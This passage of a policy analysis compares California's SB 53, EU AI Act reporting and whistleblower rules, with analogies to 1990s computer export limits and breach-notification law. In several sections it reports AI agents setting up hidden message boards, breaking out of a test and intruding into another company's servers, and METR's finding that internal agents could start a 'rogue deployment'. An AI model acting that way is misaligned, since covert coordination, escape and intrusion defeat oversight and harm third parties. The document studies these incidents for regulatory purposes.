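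Distillation also fits the form badly. A company must list any model that it modified or fine-tuned to make the new one, but if it trained the new model from scratch on another model's output, it could truthfully answer "N/A". It would have to mention the other model in a separate field about synthetic data, which the AI Office can request but customers don't receive.

Open questions go out of date more slowly than checkboxes and ranges. In the form's example of a training description, a model learns to predict the next word and then learns from human preferences. A company that trains its models another way can describe its own method instead.

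The Model Report has the best of these open questions. In it, a company must tell the AI Office about anything in the model's development or use that materially changes the overall risk landscape. The examples include a much more efficient architecture and written reasoning that people find harder to follow. A company that invented a new kind of model would have to explain it, even if half the fields in the other form no longer made sense.

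SB 53's basic fields, such as languages, output types and intended uses, will also still apply to models with a new architecture, but a harmless model and a very dangerous one could have the same entries. Readers learn much more from the risk summaries, which can last just as long because the statute doesn't name a method of assessment.

### When a release is the trigger

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. This works well for a company that releases a numbered model every few months, but less well for one that updates a single model continually, because each change may be too small to count. If a weekly update improves a model by 1 per cent on some measure of ability, after a year the model is 1.01^52 ≈ 1.68 times as good on that measure, yet no single update looks substantial.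 Comparing each version with the last one the company documented would solve this, but SB 53 leaves the company to describe its own way of deciding which changes are substantial.

The EU's trigger handles gradual change better. A company must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds, so several small changes can together require an update. If the company is deliberately changing a model already on the market, it must finish the update before releasing the changed version.

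Rules that require a report only for a new model can also miss systems of many agents. If a company sells a service in which 1,000 copies of a documented model work together, it hasn't released a new model, so SB 53 probably doesn't require a new report. But a group can do things that one copy can't, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The EU's grounds for an update include material changes in the model's tools, its computing power or the systems it is part of, and a service like this could easily count as such a change.

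A documentation requirement triggered by release doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources and doesn't quantify the gap. Some of the evidence is public, though. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

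If the companies stopped releasing their best models, the public would still get accurate reports, but only about weaker ones. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good argument against a rule that starts at release. Some insiders favour keeping the models in-house but selling products for science, mathematics and business that draw on them. A company that let customers query such a model would probably be deploying it, but selling them a proof or a drug design its staff had produced with the model probably wouldn't count as deployment.

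| Situation | SB 53 transparency report | EU Model Report | SB 53 internal-use summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many small updates to a public model | Only if a version counts as substantially modified | Update once the changes undermine the earlier justification | Only if the company has assessed the risk of its own use |
| A new service run by many copies of a public model | Probably nothing | Update if the change in use is material | Only if the company has assessed the risk of its own use |
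| A stronger model that never leaves the company | Nothing | No report of its own, though other reports describe planned models | A summary of any assessment the company has made |

### The case for a fixed schedule

*Attaching requirements to model releases*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also argues against the release trigger, because companies are in such a hurry to launch that staff will rush any document that could cause a delay. The essay recommends quarterly reports, which would also cover an internal model that was clearly stronger than the public ones and had been in use for some time. The EU's rules relieve some of the pressure by letting the AI Office accept an interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later, if it thinks the company is acting in good faith.

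Moving the trigger to the first internal use would catch a model earlier, but according to the essay, it would probably make the rush worse. The first internal use would also be hard to define, since staff may try many unfinished versions of a model before anyone decides it is ready.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has made a similar case for some time. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends earlier testing and better forecasts of what models will be able to do, rather than more tests just before release. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR also argues that periodic reports save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR planned regular assessments of each company as a whole. Such assessments avoid having to decide which model counts as new, and they can cover agents that work together.

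METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't yet make one very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. METR could give this warning without any company having to release a model. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July came close to being a rogue deployment.

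The pilot also had weaknesses that a law could fix. Any company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, and companies could remove non-public information about themselves. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and had little relevance to its core assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about those relations.

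A fixed schedule has its own technical assumption, that models don't change too much between reports. At the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about 1.8-fold in three months. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that periodic reporting uses results from an earlier model as evidence about a later one. This is reasonable if safeguards have a margin to spare, ideally enough for the models of the next six months. If AI research speeds up a great deal, companies will have to report more often, so officials should be able to shorten the interval without a new statute.

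### California's confidential summaries

SB 53 already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. An earlier version of the bill would have been more useful to outsiders because it included these assessments in the public disclosures. The California Assembly's analysis records that legislators removed them and required confidential summaries instead.

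The word "any" is a serious weakness. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, and SB 53 sets no minimum for what an assessment must include. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty of this kind gives companies a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. The company's framework is a partial check, because it must describe how the company assesses internal use, and the company must follow it.

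The schedule could also be tighter. A developer might argue that one summary a year is reasonable, and SB 53 doesn't specify how officials should respond.

Almost nothing is publicly known about how the summaries have worked in 2026. The state's page for the law, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for submitting them but doesn't give the number received, the companies that sent them or the schedules they chose. The annual public report, due from January 2027, will cover incidents but not the summaries.

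Before the Hugging Face attack, a good summary might have disclosed that OpenAI's agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May. On a quarterly schedule that began in January, a summary would have been due around the end of June, shortly before the attack. But OpenAI would have had to mention the message boards only if it had noticed them and included them in an assessment.

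The Governor of California's November recommendations would go further than summaries. They propose independent testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment, and more transparency about companies' use of AI to automate AI research. Checks during training would cover models that are never released. But a law that listed these stages in order would be based on the assumption that training ends before use begins, and some future models may keep learning while in use.

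### Redaction and the five-year rule

SB 53's rule on redacting safety frameworks also covers transparency reports. The developer must explain what it removed and keep that information for five years. Neither duty depends on how the model works, so both should go out of date slowly.

A large developer must keep any text it redacts from the documents it publishes, but it publishes only a summary of its risk assessments, and leaving a fact out of a summary isn't the same as redacting it. If an assessment runs to 200 pages and the company publishes five with one paragraph blacked out, it has to keep that paragraph, but this rule doesn't require it to keep the other 195 pages. The rule also doesn't apply to the confidential summaries of internal use or the papers behind them, because the company doesn't publish those.

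A better rule would require the company to keep the full assessment, test records and approvals behind every document, published or not, because investigators may need them. Nobody could repeat an old test without the model itself, so the company might have to keep that too. Storing the weights costs little, but it leaves another copy for someone to steal, so the company would have to guard old models as carefully as new ones.

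The EU relies less on redaction because the AI Office reads the documents in confidence. Confidential review suits details such as parameter counts, which companies guard closely and which mean little to most of the public. By the time a model goes on the market, the company must give the office its Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. It must also keep old versions of the technical documentation until ten years after that date.

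### Whether anyone reads them

Critics of disclosure rules often object that nobody reads the documents. This is quite likely with the European form. The AI Office may request only the items it strictly needs for a particular task, so many completed forms may never leave the companies' files.

An unread document can still be useful later. If a company wrote in March that a model couldn't escape its test environment, and the model escaped in July, investigators would know what the company believed in March. The simpler documents take little work. The recommended lengths in the EU form add up to about 3,000 words, which an official could read in 15 minutes. The Model Reports take much more work, but every update must come with a changelog, so an official can start with what has changed.

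Skilled readers can also get companies to change what they write. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an outside review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the danger of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A state office would need people who could do similar work.

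Such people are hard to keep. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, but two other contributors have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena expect governments to rely partly on outside auditors and assessors. They also want agencies to have the authority to make rules about what reports must contain, and the power to investigate details that officials think to ask about only after something has gone wrong.

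Even a well-staffed state office may be unable to act on the internal-use summaries it receives. State governments have little expertise in national security, and a summary about a model's hacking ability might matter most to federal officials. SB 53 expressly lets the state pass incident reports and certain whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. That provision doesn't cover the internal-use summaries, and the office must limit access to them to staff with a specific need to know. Legislators could extend the provision to the summaries, with the same protections for trade secrets and security that already apply to the other reports.

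## Whistleblower protections

California learns about a company's unreleased models mainly from summaries the company writes. Employees can tell officials what the summaries leave out, but few will if they expect to lose their jobs for it. SB 53 therefore added a chapter to California's Labor Code (beginning at section 1107) that forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers.

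### What SB 53 added

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law and report it to a government agency or to someone at the company with the authority to deal with it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that SB 53 made this older law more useful by creating new duties whose violation employees can report. Any employee can now tell the attorney general, with this protection, that a developer missed an incident report, misled the public about catastrophic risk or ignored its own safety framework.

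The new chapter covers a smaller group of employees but lets them report a danger even if the company has broken no law. A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In AGORA's copy of the Act, these employees need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The chapter also doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

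Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month, and show the reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to have a retaliation claim under the chapter. SB 53 also doesn't explicitly prohibit the company from trying to identify who wrote a report. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly, be identified, and have no claim under the chapter if the company retaliated.

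The remedies are stronger. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. A company that fires a tester a month after a report and blames missed deadlines will probably lose if it kept other testers who missed just as many. A court can also block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

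The fine for breaking SB 53's whistleblower rules is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking its other rules. A lawsuit is the more serious threat to a large developer.

### The federal bill and the European directive

| | SB 53's new chapter | Federal bill | EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can report | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors and suppliers, among others |
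| Dangers that break no law | Only those resulting from a catastrophic risk | A failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" | Not covered unless they involve a breach of EU law |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending | Applies to AI Act reports since 2 August 2026 |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May, and it went to the health and labour committee. *The Future of AI Regulation* (Smulison) describes the bill and its House companion as still pending. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported in October that the full House and a Senate committee had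 each passed a version. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

The bill has no compute threshold and applies regardless of the employer's size. The U.S. Senate text protects reports of dangers, breaches of federal law, and security lapses that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology. It defines "emerging" as at or above the state of the art at the time of the lapse, so the standard rises as the field advances. A worker who wins a retaliation claim would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation. Employers couldn't use contracts to waive these rights.

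Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove the condition that the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger. Nobody has defined an appropriate response, so an employer could point to almost any response as proof that the worker had no protection. The bill also doesn't cover breaches of state law. An employee who reported a violation of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections, unless the violation also involved a breach of federal law, a danger or a security lapse.

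The European directive covers people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, including breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before that date, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, confidentiality was the main safeguard for people reporting breaches of the Act. The Future of Life Institute warns that some member states may lag in applying the change. The AI Office has an online tool for such reports, and Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, says it covers developers of general-purpose models. Whistleblowers can expect feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. That may be quick enough for an investigation of a false safety report, but not for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days.

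A whistleblower's report in Europe at least reaches an office that can act on it. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the AI Office's new powers, including demanding documents, getting access to models, ordering a company to reduce a risk, and fining it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Institute for Law & AI finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law.

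### Reports of things nobody predicted

A ban on retaliation can cover problems its drafters didn't foresee, because employees can describe something new in ordinary words. An incident rule works only if its drafters described the right incidents in advance. No legislature had listed a secret message board for AI agents as an incident, but anyone who saw the one at OpenAI could have explained it in a few sentences. "Employee", "disclose" and "retaliate" are employment law terms, and their meaning won't change when AI architectures do.

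SB 53's whistleblower chapter also omits one technical limit. Companies have to report incidents involving frontier models, but the whistleblower chapter covers foundation models of any size. A covered employee could therefore report a catastrophic danger from a small distilled model. The compute threshold still applies to the employer, which must be a frontier developer. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI was aware of only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. Employees of a company that has never passed the threshold are protected only by the general law, whatever its models can do.

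SB 53's link to catastrophic risk is more likely to fail. "Substantial and specific danger" is an old phrase from the law protecting federal employees, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe. SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase but adds "resulting from a catastrophic risk", which brings in the Act's very high threshold of harm. An employee who sees a model behaving oddly would have to judge how much harm it might do in a single incident, which even specialists would struggle to do. The Institute for Law & AI also reads the definition of catastrophic risk as excluding any cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large.

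### Who counts as a witness

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Legislators narrowed this wording between 2 and 5 September 2025, less than a month before Newsom signed the bill, according to Winshell's article for the San Francisco Public Press. The California Assembly's analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

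Under the statute, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, which contradicts the article's further claim that employees usually get protection only after harm has happened. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but in this chapter the list only helps to decide who is a covered employee. Winshell's claims about who can qualify are better supported.

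Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies feared for their trade secrets and that too many people might use the protections unfairly. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable if employees go to journalists, but much weaker if they report to the attorney general, because SB 53 exempts those reports from the public records law. A better argument for the narrow definition is that safety staff can judge a risk more accurately, though the first signs of trouble may appear in a network log that nobody on the safety team reads.

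Congress made a similar mistake with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor's narrow readings led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the Act also protected contractors' employees. The ban on retaliation needed no updating, but its coverage was a problem because the people who saw the fraud often worked for a different company from the one the Act named.

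Outside evaluators could raise the same problem in the AI industry that those subsidiaries did. A researcher at a testing organisation may see a developer hide a bad result, but because the researcher doesn't work for the developer, neither SB 53's new chapter nor the federal bill clearly protects them. The gap will matter more as states rely on outside auditors. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. That wording should last because it depends on access to the model instead of job titles.

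### An engineer who sees the breach coming

A hypothetical OpenAI engineer in San Francisco maintains the network for test machines and isn't on the safety team. In late June 2026 the engineer notices that agents that should be isolated from one another are exchanging files. On 9 July the engineer sees signs that some have entered another company's servers. Each time, the engineer wants to tell a manager and the attorney general.

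Under SB 53's new chapter, the engineer's protection depends first on whether their job makes them a "covered employee." The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading of that term could include anyone who works on information security, because the chapter's incidents include thefts of model weights that cause a loss of property. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or part of it. The engineer may have to decide whether to speak before a court settles the question. Even a covered employee would have to connect the file-sharing, and later the break-in, to a possible catastrophe.

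The general law applies whatever the engineer's job is. Unless the company had promised in its framework to keep its agents apart, the law probably wouldn't protect the engineer in June, because agents exchanging files doesn't look illegal. By 9 July a reasonable engineer could well think that breaking into another company's servers was a crime. A reasonable belief is enough under the law, so the engineer would probably be protected even if prosecutors later decided that nobody had committed a crime.

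The federal bill would cover the engineer whatever their job. It might protect even the June report, if the engineer reasonably believed the failed isolation could let somebody obtain an unreleased model. If managers ignored the warning, the engineer could also argue that they had failed to respond to a danger.

In Europe, a report about the AI Act would have been safer in August than in July, when such reports had no automatic protection. Even in July, existing EU law covered some reports about information security, according to eucrim. The AI Act can bind an American developer because its duties reach models deployed in the EU (METR, 2026), but that doesn't mean a European court could get a San Francisco engineer's job back.

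| Law | Report in late June | Report on 9 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53's new chapter | Probably no protection | Unclear |
| California's general law | Only if the engineer reasonably suspects a broken law | Probably protected |
| Federal bill, had Congress passed it | Arguable | Probably protected |
| EU directive, for an engineer working in Europe | Not for a breach of the AI Act | Perhaps, as an information security report |

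A court might read these laws differently. If the engineer were a contractor, neither California law would clearly apply. An engineer in New York would be better protected than one in San Francisco, because New York's existing whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger. In this example, the older, more general laws protect the engineer better than the chapter California wrote for AI.

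### What insiders did in 2026

Several insiders spoke out in 2026, mostly in ways the new chapter doesn't protect. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. The following month, Mills's article described similar fears among staff at both companies.

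SB 53 probably had little to do with any of this. It doesn't protect public statements or conversations with reporters, and Coxon and Robinson had given up the jobs it might have protected. Changes to company contracts before SB 53 may have mattered more. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The whistleblower support group AIWI records that, after the publicity, OpenAI released most former employees from such promises and Anthropic dropped the promises from its standard agreements. SB 53 has no rule against companies taking back shares, which can be worth far more to a senior employee than a salary.

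Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 was in force by then, but child safety concerns don't normally involve a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law would help her only if she had reported a suspected breach of the law.

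There is no official count of reports yet. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year from 1 January 2027. The figures will leave out reports that stay inside a company, and the statute doesn't require them to include reports from other employees. For now, the lack of public cases isn't good evidence that nobody has used the chapter, because the reports are confidential. Someone in Robinson's old job who thought a published safety report was misleading could have told the attorney general without the public hearing about it.

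### When fewer people see the work

Whistleblower laws can help only if somebody sees the problem. Nobody has measured whether automating research leads to fewer reports, but Anthropic's figures suggest that it could. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), citing a securities filing, reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who could carefully read all of that code in 2024, and reads no faster now, can read about 2 per cent of it today. Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

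OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for monitoring training runs was 79 per cent. Handing over that job is especially important because a person watching a training run might have noticed the agents' message boards in May.

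Suppose each person who sees a problem has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, and that they decide independently. With 40 witnesses, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87 per cent.

With five witnesses it falls to about 23 per cent. Real people influence one another, and someone who knows that nobody else has seen the problem may feel more obliged to speak. But an anonymous report is also easier to trace when only five people could have written it, so the internal channel offers less protection as each witness becomes more important.

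AI monitors could also help. They can read far more than any employee and pass suspicious cases to a person, who may then see problems that 40 busy engineers would have missed. This depends on the company setting up the monitors well and sending the alerts to someone willing to act on them. A company that wanted fewer reports could send the alerts to one loyal manager without retaliating against anybody.

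Legislators could make that harder by requiring that serious alerts go to several people, including at least one outside the team that built the model, and by protecting everyone who receives them. Neither rule would need to name a monitoring method. Legislators would still have to define a serious alert, and a definition based on SB 53's concept of catastrophic risk would leave out most of the early signs that alerts are meant to catch.

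## What happened to older rules of both kinds

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to show which of its parts will last. Rules in other fields have had decades to go out of date. The American limits on exporting fast computers were a technical specification, while California's data-breach law is a process rule. In the 1990s, several states also required factories to plan how to reduce their pollution, without saying by how much.

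### Export limits on fast computers

In the 1990s American companies needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China, because the machines could help design nuclear weapons. The government measured power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limits from 1992.

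| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | What the limit covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 | Any computer the government defined as high-performance |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition, revised |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Russia, China and similar countries (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers (6,500 for military buyers, from February 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers |
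| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

The Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) dates the 2001 change to 10 January, less than five months after the previous change. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), from the audit office of Congress, counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

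Ordinary computers caught up with each limit within a few years. In mid-1999 a desktop with Intel's Pentium III chip ran at about 1,300 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association. That was nearly seven times the 1992 limit, and faster than the 958-MTOPS supercomputer used to design the F-22 fighter. President Clinton (1999) said in *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors* that widely used business computers would soon exceed the limits he had set in 1996. BXA, the bureau in charge of the controls, said in a July 1999 briefing that chips already on sale exceeded the separate limit of 1,200 MTOPS for single chips. By 2004 most new desktops ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

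Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many ordinary computers that needed no licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built such clusters with a combined power of about 70,000 MTOPS. Government advisers had described them in May 1999, more than a year before officials set the limit at 28,000. Running a cluster took a lot of manual work, and the Defense Department concluded in a 2001 analysis that clusters didn't match a purpose-built machine. But a country that couldn't buy one large computer could still assemble a fairly good replacement.

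### Why the measure had to go

Raising the limit couldn't fix the measure itself. MTOPS depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and left out how fast a computer fetched data from memory or passed it between processors. By 1997 a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced MTOPS in April 2006. The old formula counted simple operations that cheap chips performed for sound and video, which could make a computer seem twice as powerful for scientific work as it was. It also understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one operation to a whole list of numbers at once and were more valuable for military work.

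The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations a second, and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75, so a vector machine performing 1 trillion operations a second scored 0.9 and needed a licence, while an ordinary machine of the same speed scored 0.3 and didn't. These weights tie the rule to the architectures of 2006, but a later rule, reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, kept the formula and raised the limit after an international agreement in December 2009.

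Officials had known about the problem with MTOPS for ten years before they replaced it. In 1995 a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that changes in technology and policy had made MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. But in 1997 Congress passed a law that used it. The law also required the president to justify any increase in the level at which exporters had to notify the government, and then wait six months for the increase to take effect. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but he kept them because the statute required them. In 2002 the Commerce Department told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require changing the statute.

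This history supports Bommasani and colleagues' advice that lawmakers plan to replace a measure as well as update its value. The president could raise the MTOPS limit seven times in eight years, but dropping MTOPS took much longer.

Frequent updates also brought mistakes. Officials raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 because the computer industry said that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be on sale everywhere. When GAO contacted the ten companies named in the president's report, only one was making such a server. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below the new limit could do 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing. A limit that is raised to follow the market will always look current, but it may stop restricting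 anything dangerous.

Officials also forgot to update one of the numbers, a figure of 500 MTOPS in a provision on processing licence applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that earlier revisions had "repeatedly overlooked" it. Such oversights become more likely when a number appears in more places, and three states have now written 10^26 into separate statutes.

### Other technical wording

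Some technical wording fails even when it contains no number. *The governance misspecification problem* describes a 1967 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it did not count as in orbit. The two countries agreed on a better definition in 1979.

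Other technical numbers last longer. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is as precise as any MTOPS figure, but it can stay useful for decades because human bodies don't get better at surviving crashes, even as cars get faster. A number in a technical rule should last longest when the danger depends directly on the quantity it measures, and the danger from AI is only indirectly linked to training compute.

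### How far the comparison carries

The export limit applied to the MTOPS of each machine separately, while buyers were getting their computing power from groups of machines. SB 53's threshold similarly applies to each model separately, although hundreds of agents working together carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

Frontier AI also changes faster. The export limit took about eight years to rise a thousandfold. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would take about four and a half years to reach a thousandfold. The comparison is rough because the export limit depended on policy as well as technology, but it suggests that yearly reviews wouldn't be excessive.

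An export limit that was too low stopped companies from making sales, so the computer industry pressed hard for every increase. By contrast, a developer that exceeds the compute threshold in SB 53 mainly has to write documents and report incidents, which costs a large company little. Legislators may therefore hear fewer complaints about a compute threshold that has become too low. They may hear none about one that has become too high, because the companies it misses have no reason to complain.

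### Process duties that failed

When the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the technical measure MTOPS, it kept the duties to hold records and to report on checks of exported computers. It only had to move them to another part of the regulations. But two process duties in the export system worked badly.

The 1997 law required the president to justify each change to the limit in a report to Congress. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply computers up to the new limit, all the potential military uses of those computers, and what those uses would mean for national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the executive branch hadn't fully met these requirements, and GAO reached similar conclusions in 2000 and 2002. The president's August 2000 report discussed 22 military uses, although a government-sponsored study listed 172.

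The same thing happened under the new formula. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) examined 29 computers that officials had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002. Under the new limit, 28 of them would need no licence, a fact missing from the president's report to Congress.

The Defense Department replied that military computing had too many applications, and changed too quickly, for anyone to analyse them all. This was a weak excuse for leaving out uses the government had already listed. But the department had a point about the law's wording, because a duty to describe "all potential uses" gets harder to meet as a technology becomes more general. A similar duty for general-purpose AI models would probably lead to the same selective reports.

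The other duty was to check exported computers after delivery. These checks could matter, since investigators reportedly found an American computer at a Chinese military research institute in 1997. But China's government controlled when American officials could visit, and by January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding. Some were for computers that were no longer advanced enough to need controls. Inspectors can do little without a right of access, and if a process rule uses an outdated threshold, they can spend their time on checks that no longer matter.

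### California's data-breach law

In 2002 California passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when somebody had probably stolen their personal data. It took effect in July 2003. The basic duty is the same today, but legislators have changed most of the details.

| Part of the law | In 2003 | Changes since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | Tell the people affected | Also tell the attorney general if a breach affects more than 500 Californians (2012) |
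| Types of data | A name with a social security number, a driving licence number, or an account number and its access code | Medical and health insurance information (2008), online logins (2014), biometric data and passport numbers (2020), genetic data (2022) |
| Encryption | No notice needed for encrypted data | A definition of "encrypted" (2016), and notice required if the thief may also have the key (2017) |
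| Deadline | "Without unreasonable delay" | 30 days, with some exceptions (2026) |

The list of data types went out of date because technology changed. Few companies held customers' fingerprints or genetic data in 2003, and a stolen email password became much more damaging once people used it to get into their other accounts. Legislators had to revise the list repeatedly and will probably have to again.

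The encryption exception had a different problem. A thief with a stolen key could read encrypted data as easily in 2003 as in 2017, so the exception had a drafting mistake from the start, which took almost 14 years to correct. The later definition of encryption was much better because it covers any method that makes data unreadable to outsiders and is "generally accepted in the field of information security", so the standard can change without another amendment. This wording works much like the EU Code's phrase "state-of-the-art".

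A fixed period is easier to enforce than a ban on unreasonable delay. That was equally true in 2003, so the change of deadline had little to do with technology.

Other states copied the law quickly. A June 2008 news story on the mailing list BreachExchange reported that 43 states had passed similar laws in five years. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* reports that all 50 now have one. The laws differ in whether a company must also tell regulators and credit agencies, how likely harm must be before it has to tell anyone, and who can enforce the duty. States could therefore try different versions of the same basic duty. New York and Illinois did less of this with California's AI law, because they copied its definition of a critical safety incident exactly.

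### Whether breach notices reduced identity theft

A law can spread to every state without doing much good. Requiring companies to tell customers about a data theft might help, because customers can then watch their accounts and companies may protect data better to avoid sending embarrassing letters.

States passed data breach disclosure laws at different times, so researchers could test whether the laws reduced identity theft. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2008) used state-by-state figures from the Federal Trade Commission to look for changes in identity theft after a law passed. It found no statistically significant effect, even after allowing for differences in income, urbanisation and the strictness of the laws, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*

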